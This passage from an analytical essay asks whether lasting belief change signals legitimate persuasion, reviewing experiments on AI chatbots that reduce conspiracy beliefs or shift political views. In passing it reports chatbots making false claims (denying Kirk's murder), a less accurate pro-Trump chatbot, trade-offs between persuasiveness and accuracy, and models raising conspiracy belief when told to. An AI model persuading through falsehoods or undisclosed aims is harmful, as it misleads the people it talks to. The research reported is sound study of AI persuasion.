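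Knowledge doesn't have this advantage. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who believes something for good reasons is likely to revise the belief when she finds good evidence that it is false or that her reasons were poor. A dogmatic person keeps his belief whatever he finds. Given enough time and enough contrary evidence, including misleading evidence, the dogmatic belief should last longer. This would match the last row of the table, in which lasting change counts against legitimacy.

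Some philosophers regard a belief's survival against contrary evidence as a fault in itself. Simion, in *Resistance to Evidence*, argues that people have an obligation to update their beliefs on evidence that is available and undefeated, which roughly means that they have no good reason to discount it. On her view, a belief that lasts despite such evidence is a sign that the believer has failed to meet this obligation.

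The natural reply is that keeping a belief when no new evidence appears differs from being immune to evidence. During the engineer's month, nobody gave her a reason to think the library was safe, so it was reasonable for her to keep her belief. Whether she was indoctrinated depends on how she would respond to contrary evidence, and a month without any doesn't show that.

This reply is correct, and it shows that persistence alone is not a symptom of indoctrination. But it also removes most of the reason to think persistence is a sign of legitimacy. If no contrary evidence arrives, a well-informed engineer and an indoctrinated one will both still believe the claim after a month, so their answers to the follow-up question can't help tell them apart.

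A belief's immunity to counterevidence doesn't always show how someone was persuaded, either. Saul Kripke described a puzzle in which a person knows something, reasons that any evidence against it must therefore be misleading, and resolves in advance to ignore all such evidence. The engineer could do this after carefully following an honest load test. Her belief would then be dogmatic even though the system had persuaded her legitimately, so the way she holds it now is only indirect evidence of how she acquired it.

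A single conversation is also very different from the indoctrination that Peirce called authority, which involves constant repetition from childhood and no access to other views. Two pages about an encryption library would be unlikely to have that effect on anyone. The objection is stronger for an assistant that the engineer consults every day, which could repeat a claim, choose which other sources she sees and answer her doubts whenever they come up. Her belief might then last for years because the assistant kept renewing it, and a follow-up would wrongly count it as having lasted without help.

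Few months pass without new evidence or arguments, so the significance of the engineer's persistence depends on what she came across in the meantime. Suppose the library's maintainers published a careful rebuttal in the second week. If she read it and still believes the library leaks, her persistence is a bad sign if she couldn't answer the rebuttal and a good sign if she found a real mistake in it. She may also never have seen it, perhaps because she avoided anything that might change her mind, as in Peirce's method of tenacity. A survey that measures only whether she still believes the claim will record the same answer in every case, which is one reason to also test how she responds to evidence.

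## Lasting belief change after AI dialogues on conspiracy theories

A conspiracy theory explains an important event as the secret work of powerful people. Psychologists have often used belief in these theories as a standard example of belief that evidence can't change. One popular explanation is that the theories meet psychological needs, such as certainty or feeling unique, so believers want them to be true and ignore facts that count against them. It was surprising that talking to a chatbot for a few minutes lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories, and more surprising that the effect was still present two months later.

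Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to reduce conspiracy beliefs had failed because their counterevidence was too general. Someone who has spent years reading about why the Twin Towers fell is unlikely to change her mind because of a leaflet that doesn't address her reasons. A language model can respond to the particular evidence she gives.

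These experiments are relevant to the argument from persistence because the persuasion in them is close to legitimate. They can help show how often legitimate belief changes last, but not how often illegitimate ones do.

### The 2024 experiments

In Study 1, 1,055 Americans rated 15 popular conspiracy theories and then described, in their own words, a theory they believed and the evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into a short statement, which the participant rated from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). The analysis covers only the participants, about 72%, who described a conspiracy theory and rated the statement 50 or higher.

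Software then randomly assigned 60% of these believers to discuss their theory and 40% to discuss a neutral topic. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. In the first group, the model received each person's evidence and rating, and instructions to persuade them that the theory was unsupported. The conversations had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. Everyone then rated the statement again.

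Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). It dropped by about 21% from its starting level in the treatment group and by 1% in the control group. About 27% of treated participants ended below the midpoint, compared with 2% of the control group, so most treated participants still leaned towards their theory or were undecided when the conversation ended. They typically lost confidence in their theory, but few abandoned it outright.

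Participants in Study 1 rated the same statement again after ten days and after two months, and their average belief had barely changed since the conversation ended. The estimated change at two months was 0.03 points, with an interval from −2.24 to 2.31, so any return toward the old belief was probably no more than about a seventh of the original effect.

Study 2 repeated the experiment with 2,286 Americans but left out the opening list of 15 theories, because the list might have prompted people to report beliefs they didn't hold. The effect was 12.3 points. Only Study 1 had follow-ups, so Study 2 is evidence for the immediate effect but not for its persistence.

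Costello and colleagues report that 14% of participants did not return for the follow-ups. To check how much this could matter, they assumed that all the missing participants had gone back to their original belief. The effect was then 12.7 points (interval 9.5 to 15.9), which gives a pessimistic retention ratio of about 76% of the immediate 16.8-point effect. The assumption alone would have lowered the effect to about 14.4 points (86% of 16.8), even if everyone who answered had kept the whole change. The further drop to 12.7 is consistent with some fading among those who answered but doesn't demonstrate any.

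A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 as true and one as misleading. The conversations did not reduce belief in conspiracy theories that are true. These results are some evidence that the method tracked the truth, at least with that model and those instructions. They don't show that AI dialogues track the truth in general, because Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that models instructed to argue *for* conspiracy theories can also raise belief in them substantially.

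### The correction

The figures for the immediate effect and the follow-ups come from the article as first published, which its authors have since had to correct. In June 2026 the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about possible problems while the editors investigate. Phelan gives two reasons for the notice in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The published analysis code did not apply the same screening criteria that the article described, and an error in merging code left extraneous spliced rows in the public dataset. These errors made some of the article's exact figures hard to reproduce.

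The authors sent the journal a corrected analysis that starts from the raw data. They report that its results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and "substantive size". Costello told Retraction Watch that none of the findings or conclusions would change (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). *Science* was still evaluating the authors' assessment at the time.

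On 29 September 2026 the authors posted corrected data in the article's public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The original article reported 2,190 participants. The corrected samples are 748 people in Study 1 and 1,346 in Study 2, a total of 2,094, of whom 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation. According to the archive's summary, the reduction is still about 20%, the effect still remained after two months, and the persistence analysis keeps the original restrictions on who counts in the follow-ups.

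The correction therefore changes the sample sizes and probably shifts the estimates slightly, but there is no sign that it removes the main result. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments, which makes it unlikely that the coding errors produced the immediate effect. The two-month result is less certain, because a new experiment can support it only if the researchers survey the participants again months later.

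### What changed people's minds

The 2024 experiments showed that the conversations changed people's beliefs, but not why. People may have found the evidence convincing, but they may also have deferred to a machine that seemed neutral, enjoyed being listened to, or given in to a very long reply. The difference matters for legitimacy because a person who lowers her belief rating out of exhaustion hasn't responded to reasons.

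Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested the explanations by removing one ingredient at a time. In the first of two experiments, 1,290 conspiracy believers talked to GPT-4 under one of eight conditions. One condition copied the original conversation as closely as possible, and the others each changed one feature of it. These are the results for the conditions that changed the conversation itself or how the researchers presented it:

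| Condition | What changed | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Just-the-Facts | The model had instructions to inform people and not to persuade them | 11.6 |
| Concise | The model wrote about half as much | 13.8 |
| Adversarial | The researchers presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Overt | The researchers told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
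| No Facts | The model had instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the No Facts condition clearly reduced the effect, by roughly two thirds. In that condition, the model's replies contained an assertion that the theory was false, followed by stories, analogies and appeals to feelings, such as a request to think about the victims and first responders of the 9/11 attacks. These conversations contained less than one specific factual claim on average, compared with about 13 in the other conditions.

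*Just the Facts* reports that participants in the original experiments were told to expect a neutral AI system, although the model had instructions to persuade them. On a strict reading of the ban on deception, this counts against an otherwise fairly clear case of legitimate persuasion. If the effect had depended on apparent neutrality, it should have shrunk in the Overt condition, where the researchers disclosed the goal. The estimated loss was 1.8 points, with an interval from a loss of about 6 to a gain of about 2.5. Disclosure may therefore weaken the effect somewhat, but it is unlikely to remove most of it.

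Another two conditions tested whether the results depended on how the researchers measured belief. The statements that people rated often included the evidence they had given, so someone could lower her rating because she rejected that evidence while still believing the theory. For example, someone who had written that the path of the bullet proves the government killed Kennedy might change her mind about the bullet but still think the government killed him. When the model left such evidence out of the statement, belief still fell by 13.3 points. It also made little difference whether people rated their belief before or after giving their evidence.

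In the second experiment, 903 believers had a full conversation with the newer GPT-5.2, received a single tailored message from it, or had a conversation about something unrelated. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the full conversation, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 after the unrelated conversation. After subtracting the 1.4-point drop from both, the single message had about 79% of the effect of the full conversation. This suggests that the back-and-forth, and any rapport it builds, contributes fairly little.

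The comparisons in the first experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the baseline effect, so smaller contributions from neutrality or friendliness could have gone unnoticed. The No Facts instruction also removed several things at once, including specific facts, cited sources and reasoned rebuttal, and the model used emotional appeals instead. It would be more accurate to credit the combination of facts, sources and argument than facts alone.

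Even so, this is much better evidence of how the persuasion worked than the follow-ups provide. An overseer who wanted to know whether a chatbot had persuaded people with reasons could learn more by removing the reasons and checking whether the effect shrinks than by surveying the same people again two months later.

### Did evidence also make the change last?

Evidence changed people's minds and the change lasted two months, but these two findings don't by themselves show that the evidence made the change last. If it did, that would support the claim that reasons continue to sustain a belief after the conversation ends.

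But *Just the Facts* relies on ratings taken right after the conversation. It cites the two-month follow-up from 2024 to argue that the change is more than a passing wish to please the researchers. Nobody in that follow-up had received the No Facts conversation, which did not yet exist. The experiments therefore show what caused the immediate drop and, separately, that such a drop can last. They don't show whether a drop produced by stories and sympathy would have faded sooner.

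A belief change can last for reasons unrelated to what caused it. Perhaps few participants thought about their theory again, so nothing strengthened their belief again. A participant might also remember telling a survey that she was now only 60% sure, and repeat that answer because it had become part of how she saw herself. Both explanations apply equally well whether good evidence or an emotional appeal lowered the belief.

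It would be hard to compare how long the two kinds of change last. Belief fell by 3.8 points in the No Facts condition, with an interval from 1.4 to 6.3. To tell whether all of that change lasted or only half, researchers would have to detect a difference of about 2 points, which is smaller than the uncertainty in the first measurement. A follow-up with the 129 people in that condition would probably have been too small to detect it. Researchers would need either far more people or a dishonest method that initially works about as well as the honest one.

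In some cases, persuasion that relied on facts has also faded. *Just the Facts* mentions that loading a conversation with facts and evidence was the most effective strategy in an earlier study of British political issues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In that study, less than half of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If facts were enough to make a change last, more of the political effect should have remained.

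AI-written articles about election rumours give a similar result. WashU (2026) describes an experiment with 4,293 registered American voters shortly before the 2024 election. Some read an AI-generated "prebunking" article, which warns people about a false claim and explains what is wrong with it before they encounter it. They then read a persuasive article promoting the claim. Prebunking lowered confidence in the rumour by 0.55 points on a 10-point scale, but the effect was smaller a week later.

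These comparisons show that factual content doesn't guarantee persistence, but they don't isolate a cause either. The prebunking articles did not answer each reader's own reasons, and readers could take part without already believing the rumour. Political opinions also differ from conspiracy beliefs in many ways, including how often people hear the other side. The chance that a legitimate change lasts seems to depend heavily on the subject and the audience, so the 2024 result can't serve as a general rate of persistence for legitimate persuasion.

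The most famous case of lasting AI persuasion therefore gives no usable figure for the engineer's chance of still holding a well-founded belief after a month. Her belief is about an encryption library, she had no prior theory to defend, and she read a report. Her chance could be close to that of the conspiracy believers or that of the voters.

### The two shootings and the problem of measuring what lasts

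A later paper shows how much the answer can depend on the way researchers measure persistence. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could counter theories about very recent events, when hardly any rebuttals existed. They ran one experiment in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and another about a week after the murder of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

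Half of the participants talked to a Google Gemini model that argued against their theory. A quarter read a list of 15 facts about the event, and the remaining quarter debated with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions. The conversations about the theories lowered people's belief in them by about 7 points in the experiment after the Trump shooting and 7.5 in the one after the Kirk murder, compared with the cats-and-dogs group. The fact list lowered belief much less.

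In the Trump conversations, the model had few facts to work with. It relied less on evidence than it did against older theories, and more often pointed out how little anyone knew yet. This can be legitimate, since a lack of evidence is a reason to be less sure. The Kirk conversations were more like those about older theories, although in 34 of them the model wrongly claimed that Kirk had not been murdered.

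#### What the follow-ups asked

The researchers questioned participants again one to two months later, after another event. In the follow-up to the Trump experiment, they asked about a second apparent attempt on Trump's life. In the follow-up to the Kirk experiment, they asked about an attack on a Latter-day Saints church in Michigan and about other popular conspiracy theories, such as the idea that small secret groups control world politics. Neither follow-up measured whether people still doubted their original theory.

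This is a different question from persistence as measured by a retention ratio. It is as if the overseer waited a month and then asked the engineer whether she trusted some other encryption library. If she said yes, her belief about the first library might have faded, or it might be as strong as ever but have no bearing on the second.

Participants who had the debunking conversation about the first Trump shooting had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second incident would stay hidden from most people. New Atlas, in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, said the work suggested that a single conversation could make people less susceptible to theories about future events. But this follow-up included only 270 believers, and the researchers had not preregistered the Trump experiment's analysis. The Kirk experiment, which had a larger follow-up and a preregistered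 plan, produced weaker results.

#### Comparing the assigned groups

The simplest analysis compares everyone assigned to the debunking conversation with everyone else. Because assignment was random, the difference between the groups estimates the conversation's effect, provided that the people who return for follow-up are still comparable across groups.

In the Kirk follow-up, the two groups did not differ significantly in their conspiracy beliefs about the church attack. The debunked group scored 0.46 points lower, with an interval from 3.3 points lower to 2.4 points higher. It scored 3.3 points lower on the other popular conspiracy theories, a difference that was just statistically significant.

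The null result does not rule out carry-over to the church attack, because the interval is compatible with a modest amount as well as with none. The conversation had lowered belief in people's own theories by only 7.5 points. If a tenth of that had carried over, the difference would have been 0.75 points, far too small for this follow-up to detect.

#### The persistence coefficient

Because they expected this problem, the researchers had also planned a second analysis. It uses each person's rating before the conversation and her rating after it to predict her belief at the follow-up:

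$$\text{later} = a + b_1\,\text{before} + b_2\,\text{after} + \text{error}.$$

The quantity of interest is $b_2$, the *persistence coefficient*. Rearranging the equation shows why:

$$\text{later} = a + (b_1+b_2)\,\text{before} + b_2\,(\text{after}-\text{before}) + \text{error}.$$

Two people might be equally convinced before the conversation, after which one lowers her rating by 10 points and the other doesn't change hers. If $b_2$ is 12%, the model predicts that the first person's later belief will be 1.2 points lower than the second's.

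Costello, Rabb and colleagues estimated coefficients of 12% for beliefs about the church attack and 19% for the other popular theories. Both were statistically significant, even though the comparison of assigned groups had found no significant effect on beliefs about the church attack.

The coefficient can detect more because it uses differences between people within each group as well as the difference between groups. For the same reason, it doesn't estimate the conversation's effect. Only the conversation was randomly assigned, so people who lowered their ratings may differ from people who didn't in ways that also affect what they believe a month later.

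The researchers acknowledge that the estimate would be misleading if something affected both the rating after the conversation and the later one but not the first. They think this is unlikely because only a few minutes separated the first two ratings, but they call the results only suggestive.

Ordinary noise in the ratings is probably a bigger worry than they allow. Imagine that each person has a fixed tendency $T$ to suspect conspiracies, and that nobody changes at all. Both of her ratings on the day equal $T$ plus some random error, because people don't place a slider in exactly the same spot twice. If $T$ varies between people with variance 1, each error has variance $n$, and later beliefs rise by $c$ for each unit of $T$, then

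$$b_2 = \frac{c}{2+n}.$$

With invented values of $c = 0.4$ and $n = 1/3$, the persistence coefficient is about 17%, even though no belief has changed. The second rating helps predict the later one because two noisy measurements of a person's outlook are better than one. Real ratings will not fit this model exactly, but it shows that the coefficient can be positive without any persistence.

The researchers found no significant difference between the coefficients in the debunking group and the control groups. They had expected this because they assume that any belief change should persist to some extent, whatever caused it. But noise affects everyone's ratings, so it would produce the same pattern, and we can't tell from this finding which explanation is right.

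Even if the coefficient were causal, it would combine how much of the change lasted with how far it spread to other theories, so it would not be a retention ratio. A value of 12% could mean that people kept all of their new doubt about the Kirk theory and 12% of it spread to the church attack, or that they kept 30% of it and 40% of what remained spread (0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12).

#### Who came back

Of the 1,042 believers in the Kirk experiment, 872 answered the follow-up. Return rates were similar, at about 86% in the debunking group and 82% in the others. The researchers also checked whether the people who returned differed from those who didn't. In the debunking group, those who returned had been somewhat less conspiratorial after the conversation on one question, about whether there was a cover-up. The pattern was reversed in the control groups. This kind of selection widens the gap between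 the groups at follow-up, even if the conversation has no lasting effect.

The usual remedy is to weight the people who return. Researchers use each person's earlier answers and demographics to estimate her chance of returning, then weight her by one divided by that chance. Someone with a 50% chance of returning counts twice, once for herself and once for a similar person who didn't return. This works if the earlier answers capture whatever made people stay away, which no one can fully check.

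With the weights, the debunked group's advantage on the other popular theories shrank from 3.3 points to 2.3 and was no longer statistically significant. The result for the church attack remained null. Weighting changed little in the Trump follow-up, where return rates were almost identical.

The persistence coefficients also hardly changed after weighting, going from 12% to 13% and from 19% to 21%. This shows that the particular mix of people who returned didn't produce them. Weighting doesn't make the coefficients causal, because it corrects only for who is missing, and the changes in belief were not randomly assigned.

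Study 1 from 2024 did measure belief in the original theory at follow-up, but its results need similar care. The 2024 article reports that 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up. *Just the Facts*, drawing on the same experiment, gives completion rates of 78.0% and 78.7% in the two groups about 12 days after the conversation, which implies that more than a fifth were missing from that survey. The nearly equal rates are reassuring, though equal rates can still hide differences in who returned, as the Kirk experiment shows. If the missing fifth had all gone back to their old belief and everyone else had kept the full change, the effect would still be about 13 points. Selective return could therefore explain some of the persistence in Study 1, but hardly most of it.

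### Replications and the objection from psychological needs

Other experiments have reproduced the immediate effect in several settings. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) reports an experiment with 955 people in which the AI's arguments worked about as well when participants believed they were talking to a human expert. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* concludes from an experiment with 554 people that the effect occurs despite the AI label. These results make blind deference to machines an unlikely explanation.

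The approach also seems to work on theories that one might expect believers to defend strongly. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found that the dialogues reduced belief in theories that have been central to prejudice against Jews for centuries. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues found reductions in false beliefs about stolen elections. Several of the same researchers worked on most of these experiments, so the Dartmouth reproductions are a valuable outside check.

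Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, accepts that the 2024 study is an important step, but argues in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* that the longings that drew people to the theories are still there. He compares a conspiracy theory to junk food: "You eat it, but you're still hungry." The article adds that most participants still believed their theory, only less strongly.

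If Sutton is right, one might expect people either to drift back to their old theory or to adopt a new one that meets the same need. Study 1 gives some evidence against both. Belief in the original theory had not recovered after two months, and average belief in the 15 other theories fell by about 3 points right after the conversation, whereas a search for substitutes would have raised it. But the experiment did not measure people's needs, and two months is short for someone who has held a theory for years. A person can also lose some confidence in a theory that still meets most of her needs.

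The objection also affects how strong persistence is as evidence. If believers have a standing motive to return to their theory, and friends or websites encourage them to, then a drop in belief that lasts two months has probably survived more pressure than the engineer's belief did in her quiet month. In *Just the Facts*, the conversation still lowered belief by about 7 points among people whose friends and family mostly shared the theory, though this was again an immediate result. Nobody recorded what the 2024 participants read or heard between the conversation and the follow-up, so the average rating at two months may combine people who argued about their theory every week with people who never thought of it again.

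## Persuasion that fades: fact-checks, campaigns and political chatbots

The argument that legitimate persuasion lasts longer assumes that reasons keep supporting a belief once someone has understood them. If so, accurate explanations should usually have lasting effects. The conspiracy dialogues fit that prediction, because their effect was still present after two months. But much other accurate persuasion loses most of its effect within weeks.

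### Fact-checks and science reporting

A fact-check is an article that examines a widely repeated claim and explains whether the evidence supports it. Good fact-checks give reasons and cite sources, so their effects should last if any persuasion does. During the COVID-19 pandemic, John Carey, Brendan Nyhan and their colleagues tested some on people in the United States, Great Britain and Canada. According to Dartmouth's *Fact Checks on COVID-19 Misperceptions Need Boosters* (2022), the fact-checks reduced false beliefs immediately but had no lasting effect.

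The American and British participants answered a series of surveys. In the second, a random half read four articles debunking the claims that hydroxychloroquine and antibiotics cure COVID-19, that the Chinese government made the virus as a bioweapon, and that a group funded by Bill Gates patented it. The other half read four unrelated articles. Everyone then rated the accuracy of the false claims from 1 to 4. In the third survey, the researchers assigned everyone again to read either the same fact-checks or unrelated articles, so they could compare people who had read the fact-checks only in the second survey with people who had never read them. The Canadians took part only once, so their answers can't show whether any effect lasted.

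Right after reading, belief in the false claims was 0.23 points lower in the United States and 0.25 points lower in Britain, which the researchers equate to relative reductions of about 30% and 45%. By the third survey, roughly five weeks later in the United States and eight in Britain, the effect was not statistically significant in either country. The samples were large enough to rule out a remaining reduction of more than 0.055 points in the United States (24% of the immediate effect) and 0.087 points in Britain (35%). The middle of the British range is a little under a fifth of the immediate effect, so "no lasting effect" may be slightly too strong for Britain, but most of the effect had gone.

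Nyhan, Porter and Wood found something similar for climate change in *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* (2022). About 2,900 Americans completed all four surveys. In the first, they read an accurate science article, which improved their factual beliefs. It also made them more likely to think the government should act, as Wood explains in MPR News' *Factual climate change reporting can influence Americans positively, but not for long* (2022). In the second and third surveys, the researchers randomly assigned people to read another science article, an opinion piece sceptical of climate science, an article about the partisan debate, or something unrelated.

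Porter says in GW Today's *Study* that the improvements were "fleeting" and that opinion pieces casting doubt on the science "all but eliminated" them.

### Op-eds and television advertising

The effects of some written arguments last longer. In *The Long-Lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) randomly assigned people to read one of five newspaper opinion pieces, on subjects such as a flat income tax, or to read none. The op-eds moved opinion considerably in separate experiments with online workers and policy professionals. About half of the effect remained after ten days, and it shrank little more by the end of a month.

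The effects of televised campaign advertising fade much faster. In 2006, Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas let researchers randomise when its advertisements started in each media market and how many it broadcast. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 voters a day by telephone for *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011). They found that the advertisements strongly affected voting preferences, but most of the effect disappeared within a week or two. They think this fits priming better than learning. On this account, an advertisement briefly brings a candidate's good points to mind, and voters' preferences return to normal when they stop thinking about those points.

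The effects of arguments don't always last longer than those of slogans. The fact-checks' effects faded, as the advertisements' did, even though the fact-checks consisted of arguments, like the op-eds. They were probably also more balanced than the op-eds, since an op-ed writer has no duty to mention the best objections. If persistence were a good guide to legitimacy, we would have to rate a one-sided case for a flat tax above a careful article about hydroxychloroquine. A more likely explanation for the difference in persistence is that few of the op-ed readers heard anything more about a flat tax that month, whereas everyone in the fact-check experiment was living through a pandemic.

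### Political chatbots

In the study *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, British adults discussed political issues with chatbots for about nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model did. After a month, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

The best-known experiment on American voters needs more careful interpretation. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, asked 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election to place themselves on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump). Each then talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the two candidates. The researchers surveyed them again more than a month later, and reports of the study usually say that about a third of the effect remained. *AI chatbots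 can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, uses this to answer critics who might dismiss the immediate shifts as volatile.

The one-third figure is a persistence coefficient like the one in the Kirk experiment. Lin and colleagues used each person's change during the conversation to predict their change from the start to the follow-up, and got a coefficient of 0.34. They acknowledge that this analysis is correlational. When they instead compared people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot with people who had talked to the pro-Trump one, 26% of the original difference in candidate preference remained at the follow-up. The original difference was about 3 points, so less than 1 point was left, and this remaining difference was not statistically significant.

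Like the coefficient in the Kirk experiment, this one can detect smaller effects, but random error in people's ratings distorts it. To see in which direction, suppose people's true changes of attitude have variance $v$, a share $\pi$ of each change remains at the follow-up, and every rating contains random error with variance $n$. Ignoring the adjustment for starting attitudes, which matters little when people differ greatly from one another, the coefficient will on average be

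$$b = \frac{\pi v + n}{v + 2n}.$$

If the ratings contain no error, then $b=\pi$, as it should. But if nobody's attitude really changes, so that $v=0$, then $b$ is one half, because the error in the first rating affects both changes. Someone who accidentally places the slider too low at the start will seem to have moved up after the conversation and stayed up a month later.

Error therefore pulls the coefficient towards 50%, so it overstates the true share when that share is below 50%. Lin and colleagues tested their method in simulations covering 400 combinations of assumptions, and it recovered the true share every time. But their simulated ratings before and just after the conversation contained no random error, so the simulations could not have revealed this problem. The 26% is a safer estimate, although the data are also consistent with nothing remaining.

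About 16% of participants did not return for the follow-up. When the researchers assumed that all of them had gone back to their original preference, the coefficient fell from 0.34 to 0.25.

#### Confidence in political beliefs

In *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, Sevi and Mekik measured how sure people were of their views on issues such as housing or immigration. They randomly assigned GPT-4 to reinforce a participant's view, challenge it, or discuss it neutrally. Among the 1,293 people who answered both surveys, GPT-4 lowered confidence by about 4 percentage points on average, and did so more reliably than it raised it. The effects were still present 10 to 21 days later. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports the same pattern among 1,968 people over up to 21 days. The designs are so alike that the two papers probably describe the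 same project, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

In these experiments, chance determined whether the model would challenge a view, regardless of whether the view was true. This method does not track truth, yet its effects lasted for two or three weeks.

#### The newest models

Little is known about how long persuasion by the most recent models lasts. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 19,145 people. The models changed more minds than campaign advertisements did, but the researchers measured attitudes immediately after the conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran the longest follow-up from 2026, after five to ten months.

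### Did the more accurate chatbot have longer-lasting effects?

The experiment on American voters comes close to the comparison needed for the argument from persistence. Both chatbots had similar instructions, but the pro-Trump chatbot's statements scored 22.5 points lower for accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores came from another AI model with internet access. Lin and colleagues tested that model on 207 articles that professional fact-checkers had already rated. Its ratings correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.79, while the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62. The accuracy gap is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the scoring.

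The pro-Trump chatbot's inaccuracy did not obviously make it less persuasive in the short run. It moved Harris voters almost 4 points towards Trump, while the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump voters about 2.3 points towards Harris, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. These were different groups of voters, so the comparison doesn't show that false claims helped.

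The supplementary analyses of persistence don't give separate results for the two chatbots. The one-month figures in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* don't answer the question either, because they cover conversations with GPT-4o as a whole. The paper found that methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, but this finding concerns the immediate effect.

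Just after the conversation, people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.06 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than people who had talked to the pro-Trump one. At the follow-up, the difference was 2.97 points. The corresponding difference in voting for Trump fell from 2.22 points to 0.04. Both differences compare the same two groups of people, so each reflects the influence of both chatbots. They therefore can't show that the accurate chatbot's effect lasted and the inaccurate chatbot's effect vanished. The later estimates are also very uncertain, with intervals from 0.44 to 5.50 points for Harris and from −2.55 to 2.64 for Trump.

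The turnout results weakly suggest the opposite. The pro-Harris chatbot made Harris supporters say they were more likely to vote, and the pro-Trump chatbot did the same for Trump supporters. The persistence coefficients were 0.39 among Harris supporters and 0.44 among Trump supporters. The less accurate chatbot's effect did not appear to fade sooner, although random error could easily have pushed both coefficients towards one half.

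In the published reviews of Rand's *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one referee suggested adding or removing misinformation to test how it affects persuasion. A follow-up a month later would also show whether the effects of true claims last longer than those of false ones.

### Comparing the retention ratios

The table lists the results that allow at least a rough retention ratio. The studies differ in topic, delay, measurement and the amount of persuasion people received, so the order of the rows does not rank the methods.

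| Study | What people received | Delay | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) | An AI conversation about their own conspiracy theory | Two months | About 100%, or 76% on pessimistic assumptions |
| Corbett and Tangen, reanalysed by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues | An AI correction of a misconception about psychology | Two months | 57% |
| Coppock, Ekins and Kirby | A newspaper op-ed | Ten days to a month | About half |
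| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | A conversation with GPT-4o about a British political issue | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues | An AI conversation about a presidential candidate | More than a month | 26% when comparing groups, 34% as a coefficient |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | An AI conversation about a British policy | Five to ten months | 14% |
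| Carey, Nyhan and colleagues, as described by Dartmouth | Four fact-checks about COVID-19 | About five weeks (US) or eight weeks (Britain) | Not statistically significant; at most 24% (US) or 35% (Britain) |
| Gerber and colleagues | Television advertising for a candidate | A week or two | Little or none |

The highest figures may be partly due to their topics. Few people hear daily arguments about the misconceptions that students bring to psychology courses, but British policies and American presidential candidates are in the news all the time.

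The different delays also make the ratios hard to compare, because persuasion doesn't seem to fade at a constant rate. If half of the op-eds' effect disappears in ten days and the loss continues at that rate, only an eighth should remain after thirty days, but about half did. If 40% of a chatbot's effect remains after one month, a constant rate would leave about 1% after five months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found 14% after five months or more. The chatbot figures come from separate experiments, and the 14% estimate was imprecise. Still, together these results suggest that most of the loss comes early and that what survives the first weeks fades slowly.

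If this pattern is general, it is another reason why asking the engineer again every month would add little.

### Why persuasion fades

The simplest explanation is that people forget. A month after reading the AI system's report, the engineer may remember that there was some problem with how the library handles memory but not what it was, so she can't go back through the reasoning. If she has forgotten the conclusion too, she will probably fall back on her earlier assumption that a library with so many users must be safe.

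*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens et al., 2025) provides some of the best evidence for this explanation. Its five experiments, with 11,759 people, tested "inoculation", which teaches people how misleading messages work before they encounter any. Participants read a text, watched a video or played a game. The text and the video could still help people a month later, but the game's effect seemed to fade faster. People's memory of the lesson explained its later effect better than their motivation to guard against misinformation did.

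They measured people's ability to resist misinformation, so the results may not carry over exactly to belief in a single claim. The American voter experiment offers weak evidence that they do. At the follow-up, Lin and colleagues asked people what they remembered of the conversation. The persistence coefficient for candidate preference was 0.17 higher among those who recalled anything, which would be large next to the overall coefficient of 0.34. But the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.40, so recall may have made no difference.

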